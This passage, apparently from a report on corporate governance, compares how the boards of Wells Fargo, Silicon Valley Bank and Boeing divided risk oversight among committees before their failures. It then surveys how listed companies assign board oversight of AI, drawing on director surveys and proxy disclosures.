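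The central departments each handled their own part of the problem. Human resources had the records of the dismissals, but nobody there compiled them. Employment lawyers assessed how much dismissed employees might win in court, which was very little. Auditors checked whether the bank caught and dismissed offenders, found that it did, and rated the controls effective. By that test, more dismissals could look like better control. The executive in charge of operational risk thought sales practices were the responsibility of the divisions, the lawyers, human resources, audit and the investigators. This is the case Schuett describes, in which each team assumes another team is covering a risk. The corporate risk department didn't make anyone the "owner" of sales practices until 2015.

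As early as August 2004, a manager in internal investigations wrote a paper saying that employees felt unable to meet their goals without cheating and feared for their jobs. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer were among those who received the paper. The directors' investigators found no evidence that anyone sent it higher.

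The bank's vocabulary made the cases easier to dismiss. "Gaming", "sales integrity" and "sales practices" all suggest employees manipulating a bonus scheme. A director who reads that staff gamed their targets will think about discipline, but would probably think about fraud if told that staff opened accounts in customers' names without permission. Well into 2015, much of management believed the misconduct hadn't harmed customers, because they counted only fees and penalties as harm, not the misuse of personal information. The audit committee therefore received the cases as employee misconduct, and the corporate responsibility committee, which might have cared most about customers, had no obvious reason to ask for them.

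### The asset cap

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). The bank would also replace four directors that year. In its announcement, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed the lack of an effective company-wide risk framework for keeping serious compliance failures from the board. Gibson partly blamed the directors for accepting assurances without concrete plans or measures of progress.

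Every director had to sign the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018). It gave the board 60 days to submit a plan for holding senior executives to account, tying pay to risk, and obtaining reports good enough to judge whether the risk staff were effective. Staff in charge of compliance and operational risk had to be independent of the businesses, with their own reporting lines to the chief risk officer and to the board or one of its committees. The bank also needed a system that combined material risks from different parts of the company before reporting them. These requirements mainly concerned information and the standing of risk staff, and they didn't include creating another committee.

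The growth cap penalized delay, since the bank couldn't grow until supervisors accepted its plans and an outside expert had reviewed the results. That took more than seven years. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the order on March 5, 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), credited management, board oversight and "strict supervision holding the firm accountable". He was partly praising his own agency, but the bank probably wouldn't have worked as hard on its reporting lines without the cap.

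### Silicon Valley Bank's known risk

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology companies and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover in full. The bank invested them mainly in long-term securities, which fall in price when interest rates rise because newer securities pay more. A bank can avoid a loss by holding such securities until they mature, but it has to sell them early if too many depositors leave.

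Interest rates rose sharply in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day California authorities closed the bank.

SVB Financial Group's risk committee had a strong charter. Under the *Risk Committee Charter* (2022), it approved the company's risk policies, tracked changes in the most significant risks and had to "take appropriate action" when managers reported that the bank had exceeded a limit. It could appoint, pay and dismiss the chief risk officer, who reported to both the committee and the chief executive. It shared oversight of liquidity risk with the finance committee, and the two jointly approved the plan for finding cash in an emergency. The risk committee oversaw interest-rate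 risk as part of its oversight of the bank's risk limits.

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. The previous officer stepped down in April 2022, according to Sodali, a consultancy, which says the post was empty for nine months of the year before the collapse. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) gives the figure as eight months. Meyer reports that the risk committee's meetings more than doubled over this period, to 18, and concludes that directors can't stand in for a missing executive. The extra meetings suggest that the directors were worried, so simple neglect is a poor explanation.

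Clifford Rossi, a former risk officer at Citigroup, told ThinkAdvisor that his own post had once been empty for eight months too. He was also struck by how little risk management experience the committee's members seemed to have. The bank's vacancy surely didn't help, but the bank had been exceeding its interest-rate limits for years before the vacancy began.

### A limit that the bank met by changing its model

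According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank responded in April 2022 to a breach of its long-term interest-rate limit by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which left the risk itself unchanged.

Suppose a bank's bonds lose $5 billion in value if interest rates rise by one percentage point, and its limit for the overall loss is $3 billion. Cheap deposits offset part of the loss, because the bank can keep paying little for them while it earns the new, higher rates. This benefit grows the longer the deposits stay. If the bank estimates the benefit at $1 billion, the net loss is $4 billion, which breaches the limit. If it then assumes that customers will stay longer and the benefit rises to $2.5 billion, the net loss falls to $2.5 billion, which is within the limit, even though the bank has the same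 bonds and customers.

It was especially odd for the bank to assume in 2022 that depositors would leave their money in place for longer, since rising rates give customers a reason to move it. Managers also removed hedges that would have paid out as rates rose, in order to protect short-term profits. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a rush of withdrawals, and managers responded partly by adopting less cautious assumptions in those tests too. A committee that checks only whether a number is within its limit can miss all of this. The same problem could arise at an AI developer that changed how it scored a safety test after a model had crossed the threshold.

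Directors had incomplete information. Managers' updates to the board didn't properly highlight the liquidity problems until November 2022, and the risk measures that the board itself had chosen gave it a limited view of the danger. The charter required the committee to respond to the limit breaches once managers reported them. If managers did report them, the committee had the facts and the power to act; otherwise, it was missing one of the most important numbers it was supposed to watch.

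### Thirty-one open findings

When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Six from November 2021 concerned liquidity, and three from May 2022 concerned governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve judged that the board often treated fixing such problems as a compliance exercise. One director told supervisors that controls always lag growth.

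Treliant's *Silicon Valley Bank Review* quotes the supervisory letter of May 2022, in which supervisors found that the board and its committees had not "sufficiently challenged management" on the risk information they received. The risk and audit committees also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the performance of the chief risk officer and the chief auditor. The charter made the risk committee responsible for judging the chief risk officer, but in practice the officer still depended on the chief executive's good opinion.

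The supervisors were also slow. They noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021 but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. They also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems. The draft, the Federal Reserve's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), is dated the day the bank failed. It called for a plan to establish a risk committee with qualified members and regular meetings, although the bank already had a risk committee that had recently met 18 times in a year.

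### Sorting the two failures

| Gap | Wells Fargo | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Partial: the risk committee oversaw the whole company, but managers defined harm to customers too narrowly | None: the charter covered the risks that mattered |
| Boundary | Yes: committees and staff departments each handled a part, at least until 2014 | Possible for liquidity, which two committees shared, but there is little sign that this mattered |
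| Information | Yes: the risk committee asked for the dismissals and didn't get them | Yes: the board learned late about liquidity |
| Authority | Yes for the chief risk officer, no for the board | None on paper |

The table doesn't show that directors at both banks had powers they didn't use. By October 2015 Wells Fargo's board had serious doubts about Tolstedt. That December, Hernandez and the lead independent director told Stumpf over dinner that she could no longer lead the Community Bank effectively, but she stayed until July 2016. In February 2016 several members of the human resources committee objected to paying her on the same basis as other senior executives, but Stumpf persisted and the committee gave in.

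Bank Director's *Fed Raises Red Flag in Wells Action* describes a letter in which the Federal Reserve criticised Stumpf for resisting directors who tried to hold executives to account. But a board can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, so neither bank's directors needed more formal power to intervene.

### Pay, concealment and weak supervision

Pay is one competing explanation for these failures. Silicon Valley Bank tied senior managers' pay to short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk, so they had reason to favor short-term profit over hedging. Wells Fargo employees who cheated blamed pressure to meet targets more often than they blamed bonuses, but both came from the same sales system. Bad incentives explain why managers took the risks better than they explain why directors let them continue. Under the charter, the chair of Silicon Valley Bank's compensation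 committee also sat on the risk committee, and so was well placed to notice that managers' pay included no measure of risk.

Concealment explains a good deal of the failure at Wells Fargo. The directors found that Tolstedt and her risk officer had kept the number of dismissals from the board. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice, so the directors' account lacks her side. This explanation also favours the directors, and some outsiders didn't accept it as an excuse. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reported that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, recommended opposing 12 of the 15 directors. At Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve mostly criticised inadequate reports and poor assumptions, which can mislead a board even when nobody means to hide anything.

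People disagree most about supervision. The Federal Reserve criticised its own staff for moving too slowly and blamed the looser rules of 2018 and 2019 for weakening standards and making supervisors less assertive. Scheduled hours of supervision at the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank was growing fast. The American Action Forum puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate rises than on deregulation. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that examiners had plenty of tools but focused on the wrong things, which is plausible because the bank had 31 findings to work through. The Virginia Bankers Association points out that the 2018 law still required banks of this size to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer. That is a fair defence of the law, but it is also a reason to expect less protection from requiring a committee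 and a risk officer.

Divided oversight probably explains a fair amount of Wells Fargo's failure before 2014. There were already close to 1,000 departures in 2011, and a department required to collect the figures from human resources and the investigators could have shown directors a pattern years earlier. But most of the harmful splits in responsibility were among staff below the board. Moving the division risk officers under the chief risk officer, as the bank began to do in 2016, would have helped more than reorganizing the board's committees. Even that might not have been enough, because the chief risk officer knew about the 1,000 dismissals and didn't pass the number on.

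The division of oversight among committees explains very little of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Interest-rate risk had an owner, a limit and a rule for what to do if the bank exceeded it. The committee might have done better if its members had known enough to ask for the April 2022 figure under the old assumptions, and had been willing to make the bank sell securities or buy hedges when they saw it.

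## Boeing before and after it created a safety committee

Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank each had a committee responsible for the risk that hurt them, but while Boeing was designing and selling the 737 MAX, none of its board committees had a charter that mentioned aircraft safety. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The board then created a safety committee, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of another 737 MAX in flight. Few companies allow such a direct comparison of a board with and without a committee for the company's gravest risk.

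Most of what outsiders know about Boeing's board before 2019 comes from a shareholder lawsuit, and the law affected which facts became public.

### What shareholders have to prove

The lawsuit was an oversight claim, also known as a Caremark claim after the 1996 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery first described it. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) explained in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that shareholders can win by showing either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the risk to the board, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored it. Directors ignore the system if, for example, they disregard a "red flag" of serious misconduct.

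Either way, the shareholders must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Inattention isn't enough. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues tell directors in *Boeing* that a reporting system doesn't have to be effective as long as it reflects a good-faith effort to stay informed. The judge in the Caremark case thought this kind of claim might be the hardest in company law to win.

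The company owns the claim because it suffered the loss, so its board normally decides whether to sue. To take over the claim, shareholders must set out specific facts suggesting that most of the directors can't judge the matter fairly, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Shareholders must do this before they can question anyone under oath, so they rely on the minutes and board papers that Delaware law lets them inspect. Boeing handed over more than 44,100 documents.

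Courts used to dismiss almost all oversight claims at this stage. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, after listeria in its ice cream killed three people. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream maker, so the board had to oversee it rigorously instead of leaving it to managers. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had told directors some good news but left out the bad. The company's compliance with food regulations did not excuse the directors, because boards seldom deal with routine requirements of that kind.

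*Marchand* doesn't require boards to create committees, and Zurn stressed that directors may design whatever system suits their company. But when a risk is mission critical, the lack of a committee to oversee it now counts against directors and can become evidence of bad faith. It's unclear how far this extends, because regulators already oversaw the safety of both ice cream and aircraft. Courts may be slower to find bad faith where few rules address a danger, as with some AI risks.

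Zurn acknowledged that the dead and their families were the primary victims, but any damages from an oversight claim would compensate Boeing for its own losses. If the victims of a disaster couldn't make the company pay, shareholders would have much less to sue over.

### Five committees and the 737 MAX

At this stage of the case, Zurn had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true, though many came from Boeing's own documents. From 2011 to August 2019, the board had committees for audit, finance, compensation, governance and "special programs" (Boeing's classified work). The audit committee came closest to overseeing aircraft safety. It was responsible for risk in general and every year reviewed a process that collected the main risks from all of Boeing's businesses. Yet from the start of the 737 MAX's development until its grounding in 2019, the committee never mentioned "safety" in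 connection with the plane. It considered whether Boeing had the cash, suppliers and factory capacity to build the plane quickly.

The directors disputed this. They pointed out that the audit committee had responded to regulators' questions about battery fires on another plane, the 787 Dreamliner, and that the board had visited factories and followed the 737 MAX's certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zurn thought that isolated episodes didn't amount to a system, and that the board had followed certification mainly to keep track of production and revenue. The directors have a point about the audit committee, since an aircraft maker's risks include crashes. But a committee with a general duty to oversee risk can fail to oversee the most important one without violating its charter.

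In August 2011, Boeing's board approved a plan to put larger engines on the existing 737. Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient jet, and changing the engines would take about six years, while a new design could take ten. Directors asked about schedules, staffing and contract penalties, but according to three people at the meeting, none asked how the larger engines would affect safety. The board then gave the chief executive, James McNerney, full authority over the program without requiring him to come back to it.

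The larger engines tended to push the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down. In its final form, MCAS relied on a single external sensor, and failures of such sensors appeared in more than 216 incident reports between 2004 and 2019. In 2013 engineers proposed a way to detect false readings, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. A later internal analysis concluded that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed pilots would respond within four.

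Safety concerns at Boeing went to its Safety Review Board, a group of middle managers that had no link to the board of directors. In the summer of 2018, a longtime manager at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the program about "internal warning bells" and about hesitating to put family members on a Boeing plane. Some complaints like this reached senior executives, but none reached the directors.

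In Boeing's board papers, "safety" often meant the safety of factory workers. The chief executive did not add safety figures to his monthly report to directors until March 2019, after both crashes, and those figures covered lost workdays, injuries and near misses. The word may have reassured directors about the safety of the aircraft, which they weren't looking at, much as the word "gaming" made fraud at Wells Fargo sound like a disciplinary problem.

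Zurn contrasted Boeing with other aviation companies whose boards had safety committees. The law firm Weil Gotshal lists the six she cited, all of them airlines. Airlines fly planes but don't design them, so they're an imperfect benchmark for Boeing, though their committees show that board oversight of aircraft safety wasn't an unusual idea.

### Between the two crashes

Dennis Muilenburg, who had succeeded McNerney as chief executive, supplied nearly everything the directors learned from inside the company after the first crash.

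| Date | Outside the boardroom | What directors heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people | Management sent them nothing for a week |
| November 5–7 | The FAA issued an emergency directive about false sensor readings | Muilenburg emailed half a page saying the fleet was safe, without mentioning MCAS |
| November 12–13 | The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS | Muilenburg told them the article was "categorically false" |
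| November 23 | | The board held its first call about the crash, with attendance optional and no minutes |
| December 16–17 | | The board gave five minutes to a legal memo that included the crash |
| February 24–25, 2019 | | The board put off its own investigation, probably until regulators finished theirs |
| March 10 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people | |
| March 13 | The FAA grounded the plane | The board discussed grounding it for the first time |

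Managers didn't share the most useful figure, an estimate of how likely another crash was. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX planes then in service would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing's own analysis was consistent with this. At a constant rate, that implies a roughly 11% to 17% chance of another crash within 132 days, the time that passed before the second crash. The true chance might have been lower, because the FAA had ordered new instructions for pilots, or higher, because the fleet was growing. Either way, few directors would have knowingly accepted the risk, and the board's records contain no request for an estimate.

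This was an information gap, but a smaller one than at Wells Fargo. Directors had access to press coverage, and one of them, Arthur Collins, forwarded a summary of the *Journal* article to Muilenburg. If Muilenburg kept to his talking points on the November call, he also told them how MCAS worked, that false sensor data had contributed to the crash, and that a software update was coming. The directors had the authority to hire their own engineers or question the FAA, but they accepted the assurances of an executive who had strong reasons to keep the planes flying, with more than 4,000 of them on order from Boeing.

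A few days after the second crash, Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded David Calhoun, the lead director, that every board meeting had begun with product safety at Medtronic, a medical device maker where both had been directors. So at least two of Boeing's directors had seen a better arrangement at work years before they suggested it for Boeing.

### A settlement without a trial

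In September 2021 Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed on both grounds, the missing reporting system and the ignored red flag. She was deciding only whether the allegations were strong enough to continue, and she inferred that the directors hadn't discussed safety if Boeing's documents didn't show them doing so. In the *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors replied that she had seen only a partial record and that they remained confident about the full one. The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, so no court has decided whether the directors acted in bad faith.

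Joel Friedlander, the shareholders' lawyer, told the Delaware Court of Chancery that it would have been very difficult to prove the directors liable for the period before the first crash (*Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). He would have had to show that a proper oversight system would have been working early enough to stop Boeing from building the plane with the flaw. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger. Friedlander had reason to emphasize the difficulties, because he was defending a settlement worth about 1% of the more than $20 billion that Boeing lost. But any claim that a committee would have prevented a disaster faces the same doubt about whether oversight would have worked in time.

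A safety committee could plausibly have helped in at least one way. In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing had made unfounded claims about the Dreamliner's batteries in its safety assessments, and told Boeing to change how it assessed new technology. That same year, Boeing sent the FAA its safety assessment of MCAS. A committee responsible for aircraft safety would probably have discussed the battery findings, and a good one would have asked whether the assessments for the 737 MAX had the same faults. This is speculative, and a committee that heard only from managers might have accepted their assurances, as the full board did in 2018.

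### The new committee

In April 2019 the board set up a temporary committee under Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and nuclear submarine officer. The committee held 18 fact-finding sessions, and he was the only director at more than half of them. That August the board followed the committee's recommendation and created the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Giambastiani became its chair, and the other members were Lynn Good, who ran the power company Duke Energy, and Lawrence Kellner, a former head of Continental Airlines (Boeing, 2019).

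The changes below the board probably mattered more. A new safety organization took over Boeing's safety review boards and the handling of employees' anonymous complaints. It reported to the committee as well as to senior executives, so complaints now had a route to directors. Engineers across the company were to report to the chief engineer, which gave them some distance from the managers responsible for deliveries. Wells Fargo made a similar change when it moved its divisions' risk officers under the chief risk officer.

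Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) gave the committee "direct oversight" of engineering, manufacturing and everything else that affects the safety of Boeing's products. The 2024 charter, which the board affirmed ten months after the door-plug accident, replaced that broad phrase with a list of specific duties, and the 2025 charter kept most of the list.

| Feature of the charter | December 2021 | November 2024 | December 2025 |
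|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | "Direct oversight" | Review and recommend | Review and recommend |
| Reports on significant safety events | At every meeting | At every meeting | At every meeting |
| Employees' portal for raising concerns | Not mentioned | Review at least twice a year | Review at least twice a year |
| Private sessions for quality and manufacturing leaders | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
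| Pilot training | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Power to stop production | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The later charters give the committee better information. Directors can now hear about factory problems from the people who run quality and manufacturing, without the chief executive in the room. Pilot training is no longer on the list, which is odd given its part in the crashes, although the committee's general purpose still covers safe operation.

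None of the charters gives the committee power to halt a production line, and none contains anything like Walker's rule that a bank should delay a product its directors don't understand. The committee has to persuade the full board instead. This gap in authority is modest because the full board can act at any time. It matters only if the board is slow, as it was after the Lion Air crash, when it took 25 days to hold a call.

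Boeing has also tried to add expertise to its board. Its *Corporate Governance Principles* call for at least three directors who know aviation, engineering or product safety. In December 2025, Boeing added Bradley Tilden to the safety committee (Boeing, 2025). He had run Alaska Air Group, whose airline was flying the plane in the door-plug accident.

### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after takeoff, but nobody died. A door plug is a panel that fills the opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. NTSB investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that a contractor could repair some rivets. Nobody had made the record that Boeing's procedures required, so no inspector knew to check the plug.

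In 2025 the NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticized the FAA for ineffective supervision. It also found that the procedure for recording removed parts had caused problems for years and that Boeing's earlier corrections hadn't fixed it.

The lack of an owner doesn't explain this accident, because the committee's 2021 charter explicitly covered manufacturing and production and required senior engineers to report significant safety events at every meeting. A board shouldn't expect to hear about four missing bolts on one plane, but its safety committee should hear that factory workers often fail to record what they take apart. The public reviews of the accident don't establish whether Boeing's committee heard this.

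The best evidence about what information reaches senior managers at Boeing comes from an expert panel that Congress ordered in 2020. The panel began work ten months before the accident, so hindsight influenced it less than most such reviews, although it finished afterward. It interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and studied seven employee surveys. Its report, the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, is named after the arrangement under which Boeing employees do some of the agency's certification work. The report describes a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else about safety culture.

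In 2019, Boeing launched Speak Up, a portal for reporting concerns. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Managers didn't consistently pass those concerns into the company's safety system, and a manager who decided on someone's pay or promotion might also investigate that person's complaint. Directors who study the Speak Up reports twice a year could therefore miss much of what worries the people who build the planes. This information gap arises several levels below the board, where a committee charter has little effect.

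The panel also found that Boeing kept running its older safety reviews alongside the new safety management system, and the panel couldn't tell which measurements belonged to which. Boeing counted how many employees had finished the training courses but didn't measure what they had learned. Supervisors had made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley Bank, where the board treated fixing problems as a compliance exercise.

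The panel says much less about the safety committee itself. It interviewed one director and otherwise relied mainly on Boeing's disclosures to shareholders. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. In a hearing statement, the Office of Senator Cantwell (2024) asked for safety management systems that exist in practice, not only in name.

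### Production pressure

Even when a committee owns a risk, the delivery schedule can take priority over safety. In 2018 the board's target was 57 planes a month, while deliveries in July and August averaged about 39, and employees described the factory as chaotic. After the door-plug accident, some factory workers told NTSB investigators that they still felt pushed to work too fast. This pressure gives workers a reason to skip records, and also to keep quiet about missing ones, since reporting them can delay a plane. Missing information and production pressure are therefore hard to separate at Boeing, and together they explain the 2024 accident much better than any gap in ownership does.

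The FAA panel calculated that product safety accounted for 5 of the 116 points in the formula for executives' 2022 bonuses, or about 4%. The safety committee was already advising the compensation committee on safety measures by then, so either it had asked for little or its advice had little influence.

In response to the accident, the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 planes a month, much as the Federal Reserve had capped Wells Fargo's growth. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. The cap made Boeing lose sales if it left quality problems unresolved, a consequence no board committee had managed to impose.

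By 2026 Boeing was inspecting much more. Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026) records 475 new unannounced product audits at five commercial sites in 2025. Boeing also bought Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage of the plane in the accident, and now supervises that work directly. These changes show effort, but the number of audits can't show whether the planes are safer.

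The board's division of work in 2026 looks a little like the old one. The audit committee still has primary responsibility for how the company assesses risk, and at least once a year it reviews a process that covers product safety and production quality. The safety committee hears about the safety management system at every meeting. It met 12 times in 2024, according to Fintool's *David Joyce*, a profile of one of its members. Some overlap is healthy, as Walker argued for banks, but the overlap would become a boundary gap if each committee assumed the other was watching the factories.

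### Paperwork and safe planes

If shareholders sued over the door plug, Boeing could point to a safety committee, a detailed charter and safety reports at every meeting. A claim that its directors had never tried to set up a reporting system would almost certainly fail, even though the plug's bolts were missing. Critics can fairly object that the courts give companies more credit for documented committees than for safe products.

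The advice lawyers drew from the case supports the objection. Weil Gotshal warned directors that shareholders would argue, often successfully, that anything a board hadn't documented hadn't happened. If an agenda gives safety five minutes, a judge will assume that the board spent five minutes on it. A board that understood its engineers well but kept sparse minutes could look worse in court than a poorly informed board with detailed ones.

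The law may even discourage directors from putting safety concerns in writing. Collins's emails about Medtronic were sensible and, as Weinstein and colleagues point out, proposed a more serious approach to safety. Zurn nevertheless cited them as evidence that the directors knew the board was falling short. Another director with the same idea might raise it by phone to avoid leaving a record. Boeing's move from "direct oversight" to "review and recommend" could reflect similar caution, since it reduces what the committee can be held responsible for.

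The objection is weaker when directors face an actual warning. Zurn gave little weight to slides that listed safety as an "enduring value", and looked at what directors had asked and when. A committee that ignored a crash could still be liable, even if it documented its work well. Judges also can't assess the design of a flight control system, so requiring directors to try to find out about safety problems may be about as much as a court can usefully enforce.

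The risk of personal financial loss adds little to directors' incentive. Friedlander told the court that no settlement was plausible if the shareholders insisted on payments from individual directors, and the available insurance totaled $550 million, far more than Boeing's insurers eventually paid. The threat of another lawsuit probably gives directors more reason to keep good minutes than to slow production.

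## How Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and other listed companies assign AI oversight

Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, report that most S&P 500 companies oversee technology such as AI by adding it to an existing committee's job, usually audit. A committee with such a broad job can miss a serious danger. Boeing's audit committee was responsible for risk in general but never mentioned the safety of the 737 MAX. Relying on an existing committee is probably fine for a retailer, which mainly risks leaks, errors and wasted money. Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta build powerful models as well as using AI, so how their boards divide the work matters more to outsiders.

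### What directors say

In September 2024, PwC asked directors who had primary oversight of emerging technology such as AI. *Oversight in the AI Era*, by Parker, Berlin and Brown, reports that 57% said the full board and 17% said the audit committee. The 57% figure is hard to interpret because the full board is legally responsible for whatever it hasn't delegated. It could include directors whose boards had debated the matter and kept AI oversight for the full board, as well as directors whose boards had never discussed it.

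In Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025), a survey run with the Society for Corporate Governance, the most common answer about AI oversight was that neither the board nor any committee had express responsibility for it. At companies worth $2 billion to $10 billion, 38% of respondents chose this answer, compared with 16% at larger companies, where the most common answer was the audit committee, at 25%. Only 60 people answered the question, so a few different responses could change these figures a lot. But most respondents were corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, who probably know better than directors what a board has formally assigned.

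More boards discuss AI than write its oversight into a committee's charter. In the National Association of Corporate Directors' *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey*, 62% of respondents said their board had set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, and 49% said a committee had done so. Only 27% said AI oversight was in a committee's charter.

These discussions are also irregular. In Deloitte's survey, 70% of the larger companies discussed AI as needed, and none discussed it at every regular board meeting. Of the 50 people who described what their directors regularly receive, 88% mentioned updates on AI strategy and 56% mentioned risks, but only 18% mentioned a list of the AI systems the company was using. At a company that develops AI, the equivalent would be a list of the models it is training or already using internally. Without that list, a committee has to rely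 on managers to bring up the models that need its attention.

More recently, Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition* surveyed close to 250 audit committee members, 82% of whom described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 71% of directors said their board needs stronger AI skills. Yet only 27% considered specialised expertise very important in a new director, compared with 81% for fit with the board's culture.

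PwC also asked directors to choose up to three AI risks that worried them most. Cybersecurity, data privacy and intellectual property came first with 69%, followed by large investments without clear returns (44%) and staff relying too much on AI (35%). Much of the harm from all three would fall on the company itself. The list is sensible for most of the companies in the survey, but it would be the wrong starting point for the board of an AI developer.

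### What companies disclose

Companies describe their boards' work in proxy statements, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Wenger (2026), in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, reviewed the S&P 100's 2025 proxy statements for Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers many more companies than that, and EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* covers fewer.

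| Count | Companies | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Wenger | S&P 100, 2025 proxy statements | About 34% named a committee for AI, 20% named the full board and 46% named neither |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100, filings up to July 2025 | 40% named at least one committee: 21% named audit and 25% another, with some naming both |
| ISS | 3,048 companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500, January 2026 | 8% disclosed any board oversight of AI |

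The 8% amounts to 245 companies. If Wenger and ISS counted the same way, more than a fifth of them are in the S&P 100. AI oversight, or at least its disclosure, is concentrated among very large companies.

*Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways* (Morrison, 2025) summarises an EY review that found the number of S&P 500 companies naming a committee for AI had more than tripled in a year. The trend in technology committees is less clear. Morrison gives EY's figure for 2025 as 13% of boards, while Henderson and Smith of EY give 15% for 2022 and 17% for 2026. Unless some boards abolished their technology committees and others then created new ones, EY probably changed what it counted.

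A company that discloses nothing about AI oversight may still have a board that watches AI closely. Cybersecurity shows how far disclosure can lag behind practice. In 2019, 57% of the Fortune 100 companies that EY studied described how managers reported to directors on cybersecurity, and by 2025 all of them did. It's hard to believe that the other 43% told their directors nothing about cybersecurity in 2019. Between those years, as EY notes, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), America's stock-market regulator, began requiring companies to disclose how their boards oversee cyber risk.

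A charter that doesn't mention catastrophic AI risk doesn't prove that directors ignore it, because a general duty to oversee risk could include it. But people outside the board can't tell who is responsible for it. A general duty also doesn't guarantee that a committee will oversee a specific danger, as the case of Boeing's audit committee shows.

### The audit committee's doubts

Some audit committee chairs don't want to oversee AI. Tapestry Networks, which organises meetings of directors, brought together audit committee chairs from large American companies six times between March and June 2025. In its *Artificial intelligence and the board* (2025), one chair calls the audit committee "totally inadequate" for issues this complex and "potentially existential", given everything else it has to do. Another chair admitted that nobody on the audit committee was qualified to judge AI. That board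 moved AI oversight to its technology committee, which included two chief information officers.

An audit committee may also look for harm to the company rather than harm to the public. Parker and colleagues advise these committees to look closely at "higher-risk" AI models, and suggest that a company might define them as models whose failure or misuse could significantly affect its reputation or financial results, or create legal problems. Under that definition, a model that helped a stranger make a weapon would count as higher-risk only because the episode might harm the company. The invented company's committees also measured harm by its effect on the company, and they missed $50 billion in harm.

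Boards that divide AI oversight among several committees have to decide where each committee's job ends. Audit committee members in Canada made this point to CPAB, the country's audit regulator, which repeats it in *2026 audit committee insights* (2026). Wenger reports that at the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, for example, the full board keeps primary oversight of AI, while the audit committee discusses AI in accounting, a committee on classified business looks at AI in secret programs, and the governance committee oversees a plan that includes training developers in AI ethics.

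Keeping all AI oversight with Lockheed's full board should prevent risks from falling between committees. But it may not work well for classified programs, where the company's AI could be most dangerous, because directors outside the classified committee may have to accept that committee's conclusions without seeing the details.

### Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

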